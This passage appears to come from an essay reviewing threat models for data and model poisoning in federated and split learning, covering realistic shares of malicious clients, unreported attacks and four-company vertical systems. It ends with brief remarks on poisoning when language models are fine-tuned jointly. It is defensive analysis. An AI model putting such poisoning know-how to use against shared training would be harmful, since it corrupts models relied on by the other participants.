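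Other work has adopted the large number of clients but assumes a larger share of attackers. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients, of which the server picks 1% per round, and varies the malicious share from 1% to 30%. Against a defence called SignGuard, the paper's measure of attack impact rose from 22.47 with 5% malicious clients (500 devices) to 73.22 with 20% (2,000 devices). The lowest share tested is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for falsified updates. The defence in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* allows for any malicious share below half.

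Testing a worst case is reasonable if nobody reads it as a forecast. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested one themselves a year later, as co-authors of Khan and colleagues' SplitFed study. Accuracy in that study began to fall when 2% of clients were malicious, so SplitFed with millions of phones might suffer little from an attacker who controls 0.01% of them, but this remains untested.

The datasets are harder to make realistic than the number of attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real federated datasets are proprietary, so they also used small public ones. They created their 34,000 FEMNIST clients by dividing the data of 3,400 writers. They tested on handwriting, small images and shopping records, while the products they name predict words, recognise speech and assess borrowers.

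### Attacks that nobody would report

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy with honest clients but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. The operator has never seen the 85%, so it has no reason to suspect an attack. A backdoor is even harder to notice because it leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

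An operator that notices a problem might not recognise it as an attack, because mislabelled data, software faults and clients with unusual users can also produce strange updates. Under secure aggregation, the server couldn't trace the problem to a client. A company that confirmed an attack might prefer to fix it quietly, since a public report would worry its users and help other attackers.

For the same reasons, the lack of reports is not evidence that attacks are common but hidden. The estimates of 0.1% and 0.01% are useful because they are based on costs, which others can check and revise.

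### From a billion phones to four companies

The argument about phones depends on there being so many of them. An attacker can't afford to control a large share of a billion devices, and the server rarely picks the few that the attacker does control. Neither point applies to a vertical system of four companies. One malicious company makes up 25% of the clients, takes part in every training step, and supplies features that the others don't have.

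Suppose each company in a four-company system has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. There is a 96% chance that the system has no attacker and a 4% chance that at least a quarter of its clients are malicious. A malicious share of 0.1% is impossible, because a single company is a quarter of the clients. A phone keyboard, by contrast, almost certainly has some malicious clients, but they make up a tiny share. Dou and colleagues' tests with one malicious client in four are therefore realistic about what happens if a company is compromised, but they don't show how likely that is.

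The four companies are protected because they know each other. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider falsified updates impractical among banks or hospitals because the participants have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. A participant would have to risk a lawsuit, or an outsider would have to break in and keep access for much of the training. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast such a break-in with ordinary data breaches, which are short and steal information without changing the infrastructure.

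This argument carries over to vertical split learning better than the one about numbers, but they did not test it. A contract deters a company only if its partners can prove a breach. The server knows which company sent each activation but can't see the records behind it, so a company could blame poisoned activations on a software fault or unusual customers. A contract between companies also does less to deter a dishonest employee, who may not expect the company to trace the attack to them.

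Shejwalkar and colleagues tested false data from the companies' own users. With 50 companies, it had no effect even under plain averaging, because honest users and companies far outnumbered the bad ones. In a vertical system, honest customers can still dilute the effect of fake ones, but the other companies can't do the same to a malicious company. If the four companies share a million customers, an outsider with 100 fake accounts can corrupt 0.01% of the records. Poisoning 1%, as VILLAIN did, would take 10,000 accounts. A malicious company could alter its activations for all million customers.

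Sequential split learning also suits small groups better than large ones, since clients have to wait their turn. The tests of SafeSplit resemble a group of ten hospitals, two of them colluding, more than the anonymous mobile devices that Rieger and colleagues have in mind. If 0.01% of a million phones were malicious, attackers would get about one turn in 10,000. Nothing would average out the damage from that turn, but thousands of honest turns would usually follow it.

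For language models, the risk of poisoning depends largely on whether companies share the trained model. If one company fine-tunes a model for itself on a rented server, its bad data can harm only its own model, and it has to worry about the server. If several companies train one model together, each again makes up a large share of the clients and has to decide how far to trust the others.
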